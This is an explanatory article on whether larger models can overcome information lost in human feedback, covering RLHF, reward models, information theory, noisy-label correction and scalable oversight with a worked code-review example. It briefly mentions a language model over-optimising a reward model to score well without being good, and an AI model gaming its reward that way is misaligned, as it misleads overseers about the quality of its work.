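# Whether scale can overcome an information bottleneck in human supervision

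## What the claim says and the terms it needs

In machine learning, human supervision means training a model on people's judgements, such as the answers they write, the labels they attach to examples, and the rankings they give to a model's outputs. Developers of large language models use it to turn a system that only continues text into one that follows instructions. A model trained this way learns what its trainers want through what people report, and people leave things out or get them wrong. Researchers disagree about whether a big enough model can make up for these omissions and errors.

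The firmest recent answer is that scale cannot overcome the bottleneck. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) argues that the limit is "informational rather than architectural", so more model size, data or computing power "cannot recover information that never passes through" the human channel. An architectural limit would lie in the model's design, and a different or larger model might escape it. Its theorem states that some error remains even with unlimited capacity and ideal optimisation, because the human signal leaves something out. The paper traces this loss to noise in the annotations, distortion in people's preferences, and "semantic compression", which is the information lost when a judgement is put into words.

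David Silver and Richard Sutton, two reinforcement-learning researchers, hold a looser version of the claim. In a passage reproduced in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that relying on human prejudgement, where an expert judges whether an action is good, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". This wording allows exceptions, whereas the theorem has none once its assumptions hold, so whether it applies to a real case depends mostly on whether those assumptions hold there.

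### How a model learns from human feedback

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive, and comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, so developers next collect preference data, which are labels marking which of two answers is better but not by how much. In one example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers the second answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which could be the correct name or just the careful tone.

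A reward model then learns to score answers so that its scores predict such choices. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while an answer that scores 2 higher than the other has about an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores.

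In the last step, the language model trains against the reward model. It shifts probability towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model it started as. The penalty is there because the reward model is a surrogate, and a language model that optimises it too hard can produce answers that score well without being good. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons directly. Constitutional AI has the model criticise its own outputs against written principles. This needs less human labelling, but *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out that the result then depends on how good the principles are.

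Liu and colleagues call r latent because nobody observes it and the learner has to infer it from noisy choices. r stands for whatever makes people choose as they do, so if a reviewer reliably prefers a broken program because it looks tidy, a perfect estimate of r gives the broken program the higher score. The bottleneck claim is about the quality that people's choices are meant to track, such as whether the program works.

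### Target, labeller, channel

The latent target is what the training is meant to achieve, such as correct code. The usual notation is Y\* for the target's value in one case and f\* for the rule that assigns it. The labeller is the person whose labels, rankings, ratings or demonstrations train the model. She gives a signal S, which the learner sees. The supervision channel is the whole process, possibly random, that turns Y\* into S.

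*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) divides this channel into two stages, from the target to the labeller's judgement and from that judgement to the feedback she gives. The division is useful because she can fail at either stage. She may miss a fault, or notice it and click the wrong button.

Both happen in the following example. A labeller reviews 1,000 patches, a patch being a small proposed change to a program. Of these, 600 are sound, 300 contain a bug that she can see, and 100 contain a bug that she cannot see, perhaps because it only shows up under heavy load. She judges the last group good every time. She also flips 20% of her labels at random, whatever the patch. (Rodriguez Dominguez used 20% as one of the noise levels in experiments on real preference data.) On average her labels come out like this:

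| Kind of patch | Number | Latent target | Her label: good | Her label: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 600 | correct | 480 | 120 |
| Visible bug | 300 | incorrect | 60 | 240 |
| Hidden bug | 100 | incorrect | 80 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | | 620 | 380 |

Her labels contradict the target 260 times: she marks 120 sound patches as bad, and 60 visible and 80 hidden bugs as good. The flips are random errors, independent from label to label, while the hidden bugs cause systematic error, which repeats in the same kind of case. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) models systematic error in general as feedback that is wrong on a fixed share of cases, α. For the hidden bugs, α is 0.1.

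### Counting what gets through

To say that information "never passes through" a channel, one needs a way to measure it. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied one. The unit is the bit, the amount that a device with two stable positions can store. Entropy is the average uncertainty about something before anyone reports on it:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where the p's are the probabilities of the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A patch in the example is sound with probability 0.6, which gives H(Y\*) ≈ 0.97 bits, or about 971 bits for all 1,000 verdicts.

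Mutual information, written I(Y\*;S), is how far that uncertainty falls once the signal arrives:

$$I(Y^*;S) = H(Y^*) - H(Y^* \mid S)$$

The subtracted term is the uncertainty about the target that remains once the signal is known, which Shannon called the equivocation. If the signal fully determines the target, the equivocation is zero and the signal carries all the information about the target. If the signal is independent of the target, the mutual information is zero.

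Counting mistakes is a poor substitute for this, as the *Mathematical Theory of Communication* shows with a worked example. A line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets 1 in 100 wrong. The recipient cannot tell which digits are wrong, and this uncertainty reduces the information received by 81 bits a second, to 919, even though 990 digits arrive correctly. If the error rate were one half, the line would transmit no information, although half the digits would still be correct by chance. At the labeller's 20% error rate, it would transmit about 278 bits a second.

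Her labels carry less information than that because she also misses the hidden bugs. Someone who saw the labels but not the patches would learn about 0.15 bits from each label, or roughly 151 of the 971 bits. Without the random flips, this would rise to 0.56 bits per label, and the hidden bugs would account for all of the 0.41 bits per patch still missing.

Shannon also proved that the equivocation is the minimum amount of extra information needed to correct the errors. In his setup, an observer sees both the original message and the garbled copy, and sends corrections over a second line. That line needs a capacity at least equal to the equivocation, or some fixed share of the errors will remain. To correct the labeller's record after the flips are gone, the observer would have to know which patches are bad and send about 414 bits, enough to pick out the 100 bad patches among the 700 that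 the labeller would pass.

All of these figures apply to a learner that has access only to the labels. A real learner also has access to the patches, and much of the dispute is about how much difference that makes.

### Four parts of a model's error

Scale removes several kinds of error, and the claim is not about those, so it does not amount to a general pessimism about scale.

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, divide the error of a trained network into three parts. Approximation error is what the network cannot represent: the distance between the best network of the given design and the best predictor of any kind. Statistical error comes from having a finite sample in place of the whole population. Optimisation error is what remains when training stops short of the best fit to that sample. Together they bound the excess loss:

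$$\mathbb{E}[L(\hat\varphi)] - L^* \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{app}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{sta}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$$

L is the expected loss on fresh labelled examples, φ̂ is the trained network, and L\* is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. Roughly, a larger network reduces the first part, more data reduces the second, statistical part, and more or better training reduces the third. The parts interact, since a larger network can increase the statistical part unless something else, such as a limit on the size of its weights, prevents this.

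However, the target does not appear in that bound. Every term refers to the labels, and L counts disagreement with them. Suppose all three parts shrink to zero in the patch example. The model then gives each patch the verdict the labeller would usually give it, passing 700 patches and rejecting 300. It still disagrees with 20% of her labels, because nobody can predict a random flip. This model is perfect by the standard of the bound, but it is wrong about 100 patches.

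Those 100 are the fourth part, the difference between the labels and the target. With g for the best possible predictor of the labels, a simple inequality separates it from the rest:

$$P(\hat\varphi \neq Y^*) \;\le\; P(\hat\varphi \neq g) + P(g \neq Y^*)$$

Scale can drive the first term on the right towards zero, but the second does not depend on the model and stays at 10% in the example. The second term is an error floor, which is the excess error on the latent target that remains even with unlimited data, model size and compute. According to the bottleneck claim, human supervision leaves such a floor whenever the labeller's signal loses relevant information about the target.

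### Three premises

One premise is that the loss is permanent, so a million more labels from the same source won't convey what one label leaves out. In the example, however, the labels are wrong 260 times in 1,000, while a model that has learned them perfectly is wrong only 100 times. Some of the loss is evidently recoverable, so anyone stating the premise needs to specify which part isn't.

The claim also requires that nothing about the target arrives by another route. Rodriguez Dominguez assumes this in the formal set-up, where everything the learner gets about Y\* flows through the human, and then states the condition more softly, saying that the framework applies only when human supervision is the "primary information source" about the target. Primary is weaker than sole. A secondary source that happened to flag the 100 hidden bugs, such as a test that runs the code under load, would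 remove the entire floor in the example. There is a less obvious route as well. As Liu and colleagues derive, the ideal result of the last training step is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where π_ref is the model before that step and τ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The finished model is the earlier model reweighted by the reward, so whatever the earlier model knew about code is still a factor in the product. People wrote most of the text that it learned from, but this labeller did not, and her blind spots need not be theirs.

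The remaining premise is that computation adds nothing. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) states it for models that reason at length before answering:

$$I(A^*;R) \le I(A^*;(\Theta,X))$$

A\* is the correct answer, R is what the reasoning produces, Θ is the model's weights and X is the prompt. However long the model thinks, it ends up with no more information about the correct answer than the weights and the prompt already held. According to the same appendix, the inequality limits information but does not directly limit quality. This matters for the patches because a labeller can miss a bug that is visible in the text of the patch. In that case, the prompt already contains the information for any model able to work it out.

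## What the data-processing inequality and sufficiency prove

The information-theoretic case for the bottleneck rests on one theorem, the data-processing inequality. It applies to variables that form a chain, written Y\* → S → Θ, in which Θ depends on the target only by way of S. Θ is whatever a learner makes out of the labeller's signal, such as a set of trained weights. For any such chain,

$$I(Y^*;\Theta) \le I(Y^*;S)$$

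The proof needs only the chain rule for mutual information, which splits what S and Θ jointly reveal about Y\* in either order:

$$I(Y^*;S,\Theta) = I(Y^*;S) + I(Y^*;\Theta\mid S) = I(Y^*;\Theta) + I(Y^*;S\mid\Theta)$$

The term I(Y\*;Θ | S) is what Θ adds for someone who already has S. In a chain it adds nothing, so the term is zero and

$$I(Y^*;\Theta) = I(Y^*;S) - I(Y^*;S\mid\Theta)$$

Mutual information is never negative, so the left side cannot exceed I(Y\*;S). Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, reach the same result using entropies: extra information never raises the average uncertainty about the target, and Θ adds no information about it once S is known.

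The proof places no condition on how the learner gets from S to Θ, so the bottleneck claim applies equally to a learner that only records the verdicts and to one that runs gradient descent on a trillion parameters for a month. The claim therefore depends heavily on whether the chain describes training accurately.

### Signals that lose nothing

The two sides are equal when I(Y\*;S | Θ) = 0, which means that Θ has kept everything in S that bears on the target. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient, a term that goes back to Ronald Fisher. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard definition: a statistic T is sufficient for an unknown q if, once T is fixed, the distribution of the data no longer depends on q. Equivalently, the probability of the data factors as

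$$f_q(x) = g_q(T(x))\,h(x)$$

so that the unknown meets the data x only through T. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient. If 7 of 10 flips came up heads, all 120 possible orders are equally likely whatever the bias, and the order can go.

The coin also shows that processing can make an estimate much better even though, by the inequality, it adds no information about the coin. An estimate of the bias that uses only the first flip has variance q(1−q). Averaging this estimate over all orders of the flips with the observed number of heads gives the share of heads, which has variance q(1−q)/n for n flips. This is an instance of the Rao–Blackwell theorem.

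Rodriguez Dominguez calls the labeller's signal sufficient if it leaves no uncertainty about Y\*. For code, this agrees with the definition above. The patch determines whether it is correct, so a label that kept everything relevant in the patch would also determine this.

The labeller's verdicts fall short of that even without her random flips. Without them, a rejection leaves no uncertainty, but a pass leaves a one-in-seven chance of a hidden bug, which is 0.592 bits of uncertainty. Since 70% of her verdicts are passes, the average uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.592 = 0.414 bits. The target's entropy is 0.971 bits, so each noiseless label carries 0.971 − 0.414 = 0.557 bits. With the flips, 62% of the labels are "good" and the average uncertainty rises to 0.62 × 0.771 + 0.38 × 0.900 = 0.820 bits, so each label carries only 0.151 bits.

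### Which signal is better to have

Bits measure information without regard to its use, but signals can also be compared by how well they support decisions. One signal is a garbling of another if it can be produced from the other by adding noise, without looking at the target. The labeller's flipped labels, for example, are a garbling of her unflipped ones. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved that S′ is a garbling of S exactly when S does at least as well as S′ in every decision problem.

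One half of the proof is short. In *On Experiments*, van Rooyen (2025) describes a decision rule as a map from signals to actions and its risk as the expected loss. Someone with the unflipped labels can match the risk of any rule that uses the flipped labels, under any loss function, by flipping 20% of the labels and applying the same rule. They may do better by leaving the labels unflipped. For the other half, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a separating-hyperplane argument to show that if S′ is not a garbling of S, then S′ is strictly better for some decision problem and some prior beliefs.

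The computing power of the person with the garbled labels makes no difference here, because the rival can copy whatever procedure that person uses. Beyond that, she only needs to be able to do the garbling. This takes almost no computation when the garbling is done by coin flips, but some garblings are hard to compute, and the computational objections to the inequality start from those cases.

*Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) treats sufficiency as a special case of the same scheme, in which one signal comes from the other by a fixed rule with no randomness, as the count of heads comes from a sequence of coin flips. Someone who has only the count can draw an order at random and get a sequence just as useful as the original, so neither signal is better than the other for any decision.

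Many pairs of signals have no such ranking, because neither is a garbling of the other. Suppose a second, more cautious reviewer rejects all 400 faulty patches, but also 150 of the 600 sound ones. His verdicts carry 0.506 bits per patch, a little less than the labeller's 0.557. If all mistakes are equally bad, the labeller's verdicts are better, with 100 mistakes against 150. If shipping a bug is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound patch, the best use of the labeller's verdicts is to reject everything, for a loss of 600, while following the reviewer's gives a loss of 150. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) gives the general reason, which is that a signal's usefulness depends on how much of the information it preserves is relevant to the decision. A count of missing bits is therefore not enough to conclude that a model will do badly at any particular task.

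### From missing bits to errors

Two further results turn bits into error rates. Fano's inequality concerns a guess V̂ at an unknown V with M possible values, where the guess is wrong with probability P_e:

$$H(V\mid\hat V) \le H_2(P_e) + P_e\log_2(M-1)$$

H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Scarlett and Cevher explain the right-hand side as two questions. The first is whether the guess is correct, which carries at most H₂(P_e) bits of uncertainty. If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability P_e, the second is which of the other M − 1 values is correct. High remaining uncertainty therefore forces a high error rate. A patch has only two possible verdicts, so the last term is zero, and H₂(P_e) must be at least the uncertainty that remains once the label is known.

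The other result is Shannon's rate–distortion function. It is the smallest number of bits that a channel must carry about Y\* to keep the average distortion d, which here is just the error rate, at or below D:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat y\mid y^*)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(Y^*,\hat Y)]\le D} I(Y^*;\hat Y)$$

For the patches, R(D) = 0.971 − H₂(D) when D is at most 0.4, which is the error rate of someone who approves every patch. An error rate of 10% therefore requires at least 0.502 bits.

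| What the observer sees | Bits about Y\* | Lowest possible error | Fano's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Label with 20% flips | 0.151 | 26% | 25.5% |
| Cautious reviewer's verdict | 0.506 | 15% | 9.9% |
| Noiseless label | 0.557 | 10% | 8.3% |

The third column comes from counting. An observer who has only the noiseless label can do no better than to accept what the labeller passes and reject what she rejects. That is wrong for the 100 hidden bugs, so the error rate can't fall below 10%. The bounds are lower than this minimum because they describe an ideal channel with the same number of bits. An ideal channel would leave equal doubt after either verdict, whereas her verdicts leave doubt only about the patches she passes.

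Rodriguez Dominguez builds his information-theoretic floor from these parts. The learner's distortion D_Θ requires at least R(D_Θ) bits, the data-processing inequality caps the available bits at I(Y\*;S), and so

$$R(D_\Theta) \le I(Y^*;\Theta) \le I(Y^*;S)$$

If the human channel carries fewer bits than perfect performance requires, some distortion has to remain. With the flipped labels, the minimum distortion for the patches would be 25.5%.

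### The model also reads the patch

The 25.5% cannot be a limit on trained models, because a model that has learned perfectly from those same flipped labels is wrong about only 10% of patches, the ones with hidden bugs.

Fano's inequality and the rate–distortion function, applied as above, limit a verdict computed from Θ alone. A trained model computes its verdict from both Θ and the patch X. Rodriguez Dominguez lets the learner observe both X and S in his formal set-up, but he leaves X out of the chain Y\* → S → Θ. Because of this omission, the first inequality in his derivation fails.

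Suppose, for example, that the weights encode a perfect bug checker, and that the share of sound patches is already known to be 60%. Studying the weights without seeing the next patch would reveal nothing about whether that patch is sound, so I(Y\*;Θ) is zero for it. By the derivation above, the checker would have to be wrong 40% of the time, yet it is never wrong when it is given the patch.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk believe that in many if not most real classification problems the class is a deterministic function of the input, though they allow for exceptions, such as when human labellers cannot agree on a class (*Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, 2018). In the notation used here, Y\* = f\*(X), so H(Y\* | X) = 0 and the patch carries all 0.971 bits about its own correctness. A labeller who says "bad" therefore gives the learner no fact that is missing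 from the patch.

She does supply evidence about which function the learner should compute. "Free of bugs", "tidy" and "under fifty lines" are all functions of the patch, and nothing in the patch shows which of them the developers want. The labels have to identify the rule f\*, which the learner can then apply using only the patches.

Picking a rule can take far less information than its verdicts contain. Suppose the learner starts with 1,024 equally likely candidate rules. Picking one takes 10 bits. Applying it to a million new patches produces a million correct verdicts, which together have about 971,000 bits of entropy. Those bits did not pass through the labeller, and no theorem requires them to.

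Scarlett and Cevher work out how many observations such a choice takes. A yes-or-no observation carries at most one bit, so n of them leave an error probability of at least

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{n+1}{\log_2 M}$$

when the learner has to identify one of M equally likely hypotheses. With 1,024 rules and four labels, a learner picks the wrong rule at least half the time. For large M the requirement is roughly log₂ M observations, which is about 20 for a million rules. These are minimum numbers. A label on which all the remaining candidates agree tells the learner nothing new, and random flips push the number up.

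### The inequality for the rule

The data-processing inequality holds for rules as well as for cases, provided that the inputs stay in the formula. Let a learner train on n patches X₁, …, Xₙ with labels S₁, …, Sₙ, and let it have no other source of information about f\*. Then

$$I(f^*;\Theta \mid X_1,\dots,X_n) \le I(f^*;S_1,\dots,S_n \mid X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

The proof is the one given at the start of the section, with every term conditioned on the patches. Scarlett and Cevher give this conditional form for inputs that do not depend on earlier answers. If the learner uses previous labels to choose each new patch, their version includes the patches in the mutual information instead of conditioning on them, and the bound becomes I(f\*;X₁, …, Xₙ, S₁, …, Sₙ).

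Unlike the 0.151 bits per label, the right-hand side can grow with each new label until it reaches H(f\*), the total uncertainty about the rule. Scarlett and Cevher show that if each label depends only on its own patch and the rule, apart from independent noise, the total is at most the sum of the information each label carries individually. So information about the rule accumulates across cases, but information about a single case does not.

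*The Alignment Bottleneck* shows how much depends on which of the two is in play. Its lower bound conditions on the context that the learner sees, so it avoids the mistake of leaving out the input. It supposes M possible targets, each with a matching action that costs at most ε on its own target and at least ε + Δ on any other. If the feedback carries at most C bits, Fano's inequality gives an average loss of

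$$R \ge (\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right)$$

whenever the right side is positive. With 1,024 targets, one bit of feedback and a loss that simply counts errors, R is at least 0.8. The paper concludes that more labels alone cannot get past this bound. However, the learner in the theorem receives one piece of feedback for each newly drawn target. Ten labels about the same target could carry ten bits between them, and then the bound would no longer rule anything out. The conclusion is right for a target that is new every time and wrong for one fixed rule behind all the labels, which is the usual situation when developers train a model to write correct code.

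The main theorem in Rodriguez Dominguez does not use the data-processing inequality. It assumes, among other things, that every predictor that fits the labels best has an excess error of at least some γ > 0 on the target, and concludes that a learner that converges to the best fit keeps an excess error of at least γ. This is valid, but it assumes the error floor instead of deriving it. The abstract says the floor is positive whenever the human channel is not sufficient for the target, which is too strong. Suppose we remove the 100 hidden bugs from the patch example and keep the 20% flips. Each label still leaves doubt about its patch, so the channel is not sufficient. But the labeller's usual verdict is now correct for every remaining patch, so the predictor that fits her labels best makes no mistakes.

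Once the example includes hidden bugs again, the corrected inequality does imply a loss of information. "Free of bugs" and "free of bugs that this labeller can see" are different rules, but she labels patches the same way under both. Her labels therefore carry zero bits about which rule the developers want, however many patches she labels.

Neither side of the corrected inequality contains a term for model size, training time or the quality of the optimiser. If the labels don't determine which of two rules is correct, a learner of any size that has only those labels and patches can't determine it either. The proof assumes that, given the patches, Θ depends on f\* only through S₁, …, Sₙ. A network that starts from random weights and trains on nothing else meets that condition, but it fails for a language model already trained on a large amount of public code, along with its bug reports and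 test suites.

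## Noisy labels and how many of them are enough

Independent errors make each label less informative, but they don't put anything permanently out of reach. Suppose the labeller in the patch example judges each patch five times, and each time flips her verdict with probability 20%, whatever she did before. The majority of the five then misreports her real opinion only if she flips at least three of them:

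$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{5-k} \approx 0.058$$

With 15 labels per patch, the figure is about 0.4%. The expected number of errors against the latent target also falls, but levels off at 100.

| Labels per patch | Errors on the 900 other patches | Errors on the 100 hidden bugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| 5 | 52.1 | 94.2 | 146.3 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 99.6 | 103.4 |

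With one label per patch, the labeller rejects 20 of the 100 hidden bugs by chance. Repeating the labels removes this noise and leaves her opinion, which is wrong about all 100. Unlimited repeats raise the information her labels carry about a patch from 0.151 to 0.557 bits, but they cannot supply the remaining 0.414 bits.

Developers don't need 15 opinions on the same patch, and few would pay for them. A model fits one rule to many similar patches, so the flipped labels largely cancel out even when each patch has only one label.

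### One target, or a new one every time

A channel's capacity is the most information that one use of it can carry. For a yes-or-no label that the labeller flips with probability p, it is

$$C = 1 - H_2(p)$$

which comes to 0.278 bits at 20% flips, 0.119 at 30%, 0.029 at 40% and zero at 50%. *The Alignment Bottleneck* gives each of its two stages a capacity, one for forming a judgement and one for expressing it. Two stages in a row can't carry more than the weaker one does, so an expert who understands a patch perfectly but can only click thumbs up or thumbs down passes on at most one bit. The paper takes the smaller capacity in each context, averages over contexts, and puts the result into Fano's inequality.

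The resulting lower bound doesn't depend on the number of labels, because it covers a single piece of feedback about a newly drawn target. In the paper's training set of m examples, each example also has its own target. The information about all m targets together is at most m times the capacity, plus a term for what the contexts reveal. So in the paper's formulas, information grows with the number of labels, but it is spread over m different targets.

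Now keep the target fixed. Let it be one of 1,024 equally likely rules, which takes 10 bits to identify, and let the labeller flip 30% of her labels. After n labels, the probability of picking the wrong rule satisfies

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{0.119\,n + 1}{10}$$

This is 0.888 after one label and about 0.42 after 40. At about 76 labels it reaches zero and no longer rules anything out. (The exact form of Fano's inequality still forces an error of about 6% at that point, and becomes empty at 85.)

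A bound that rules nothing out doesn't prove that 76 labels are enough. For the learner to succeed, different rules also have to produce different distributions of labels. Suppose that any two rules disagree on half of all patches, that developers pick the patches at random, and that the learner chooses the rule that contradicts the fewest labels. With n labels, the chance that a particular wrong rule fits at least as well as the right one is at most 0.958ⁿ. There are 1,023 wrong rules, so the total chance of a mistake falls below 1% at about 270 labels.

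If instead the 1,024 rules form 512 pairs, and the labeller treats both rules in a pair alike, as she does with "free of bugs" and "free of bugs that she can see", her labels can supply at most 9 bits. The bound still becomes empty at 76 labels, because it counts the full 0.119 bits for every label. But the learner still picks the wrong rule at least half the time, even after a million labels.

The bound in *The Alignment Bottleneck* applies to a model that writes for a stream of new users and has to learn each user's taste from that user. If there are 1,024 equally likely tastes, then by the paper's formula the model needs at least 8 bits of information per user for an error rate of 10%. When each label has a 30% chance of being flipped, that takes at least 68 labels from each user, and labels from other users don't count towards the total.

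### Correcting for errors of a known kind

A majority vote needs labels that are correct more often than not. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues use a weaker condition. They allow positive and negative examples to have different flip rates, ρ₊ and ρ₋, and require only that the two rates add up to less than 1. If the rates add up to exactly 1, both classes receive a positive label equally often, so the labels carry no information.

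A lenient labeller might pass every sound patch and, at random, 60% of the faulty ones. A majority vote over repeated labels from her would usually pass a faulty patch. But her labels still distinguish the two kinds of patch, because she passes faulty ones less often, and a single rejection proves a fault. Natarajan and colleagues show that a learner can correct for such noise by accepting a patch only if the chance of a "good" label exceeds (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, where ρ₊ is the share of sound patches she rejects and ρ₋ is the share of faulty ones she passes. Here that threshold is 80% instead of the usual 50%.

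Their other method changes the loss function:

$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - \rho_y\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

Here t is the prediction, y is the observed label, −y is the opposite label, and ℓ is the ordinary loss. Suppose 20% of the labels in each class are flipped, and ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The corrected loss is then 4/3 when the prediction disagrees with the observed label and −1/3 when it agrees. A correct prediction agrees with 80% of the labels, so its average loss is 0. A wrong prediction agrees with only 20%, so its average loss is 1. These are the same average losses as with clean labels.

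It also makes the estimates more variable. The sampling term in the error bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). Since sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the number needed grows with the square of that factor, to roughly 2.8 times as many when 20% of the labels in each class are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are. On a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, the methods still achieved over 88% accuracy. The theorems assume that the learner knows the flip rates, but in the experiments Natarajan and colleagues tuned them by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that did best on held-out data.

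None of this helps with hidden bugs, because the correction assumes that the flip rate depends only on the class. The original labeller passes 20% of visible bugs and 80% of hidden ones. A learner that lumps them together estimates a flip rate of 35% for faulty patches and moves its threshold to 57.5%. Hidden bugs and sound patches both get a "good" label 80% of the time, so no threshold can separate them.

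With several annotators, the flip rates usually differ from person to person, and nobody knows them in advance. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate them during training. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

$$P(\text{label}=y) = \beta_i\,P_\theta(y\mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

K is the number of possible labels, and βᵢ is the reliability of annotator i. Training fits the β's together with the model's weights, and requires only a record of which annotator gave which label. An annotator whose labels follow no pattern that the model can learn gets a low β and has little influence. The method works even when each example has only one label, which makes a majority vote impossible.

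On three datasets with real crowdsourced labels, the method beat the best alternative in all 12 configurations, by 2.9 points on average. The training pools consisted of the least and most reliable annotators, though, and the method benefits from such a wide range of reliability. In simulations it beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations, and the advantage persisted when each annotator's mistakes followed their own fixed pattern. A mistake shared by all the annotators would be harder to handle, because a careful annotator who avoided it would look unreliable.

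### Models that outperform the people they imitate

Averaging can even make a model better than everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next move in online chess games, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

The effect depends on how the model picks its moves. A model that perfectly fits the data reproduces the mixture of all the players' choices, including their blunders. The paper proves that sampling from this mixture can't beat the best player, because an average can't exceed its highest value. Lowering the temperature concentrates the sampling on the most probable moves, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. One player's blunder is rarely the move that most of the others would make, so the vote removes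 it. Lowering the temperature of the 1000 model raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

The same applies to the patches. A model that has learned the labels perfectly gives a sound patch an 80% chance of a "good" label. If it samples its verdicts, it reproduces the labels' 20% error rate. It avoids these errors by always choosing the more probable verdict.

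The chess model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. According to the paper, this is probably because its data lacked diversity, and the players in that dataset did vary less in their choices, at least in common positions. The paper also stresses that the effect is only the removal of errors, and is not evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pushed the idea further with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on what these experts wrote. The model answered over 80% of the questions correctly because the experts' wrong answers were scattered. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer still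 got the most votes. With yes-or-no verdicts, the 80 wrong experts would all give the same answer and outvote the other 20.

Real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues note, and then their errors don't cancel. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, accordingly defines a diverse crowd as one whose errors are only weakly correlated, rather than one whose estimates are merely spread out. A standard formula shows how much correlation matters. If each estimate has error variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has variance

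$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

More people shrink the second term but not the first. With a correlation of 0.1, an unlimited crowd is worth only ten independent people.

A model can still outperform a crowd with shared misconceptions if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues tested this by assigning topics to each simulated expert and varying how closely the experts kept to them. When the experts rarely strayed, the most common answer on a topic came from those who knew it, and the model became accurate even though each expert knew only a fraction of the facts.

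### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any single expert to answer, but an expert may still be able to rule out an answer. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may be certain that the heart isn't the problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) builds a procedure on such judgements, which are known as complementary labels. Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. A randomly chosen specialist says only whether their own answer is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" gives a complementary one.

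The rejections alone are enough to measure a model's accuracy A. Let q be the share of questions on which the model avoids the option that the specialist rejected. A wrong answer from the model coincides with the rejected option with probability 1/(K − 1), because the specialist was a random choice. So q = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

A complementary label rejects one wrong option, chosen at random, instead of giving the correct answer. With four options, a model that avoids the rejected option 90% of the time is correct 70% of the time. A complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one, so the evaluation needs more of them. Matching the variance of n ordinary labels takes (1 + (K − 2)/A) n complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. In this example, that is about 3.9 times as many.

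Yin and colleagues also used this estimate of accuracy to guide an automated search for better AI agent designs, and the agents' performance improved. Nobody on the panel has to know the complete answer, but every option needs a specialist who judges it correctly, so the procedure can't supply knowledge that the whole panel lacks.

### Comparisons made with little attention

If people who compare two answers split evenly, standard reward modelling concludes that the answers are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one answer may be much better and few people may have looked closely enough to notice. The paper models the log-odds of a choice as

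$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

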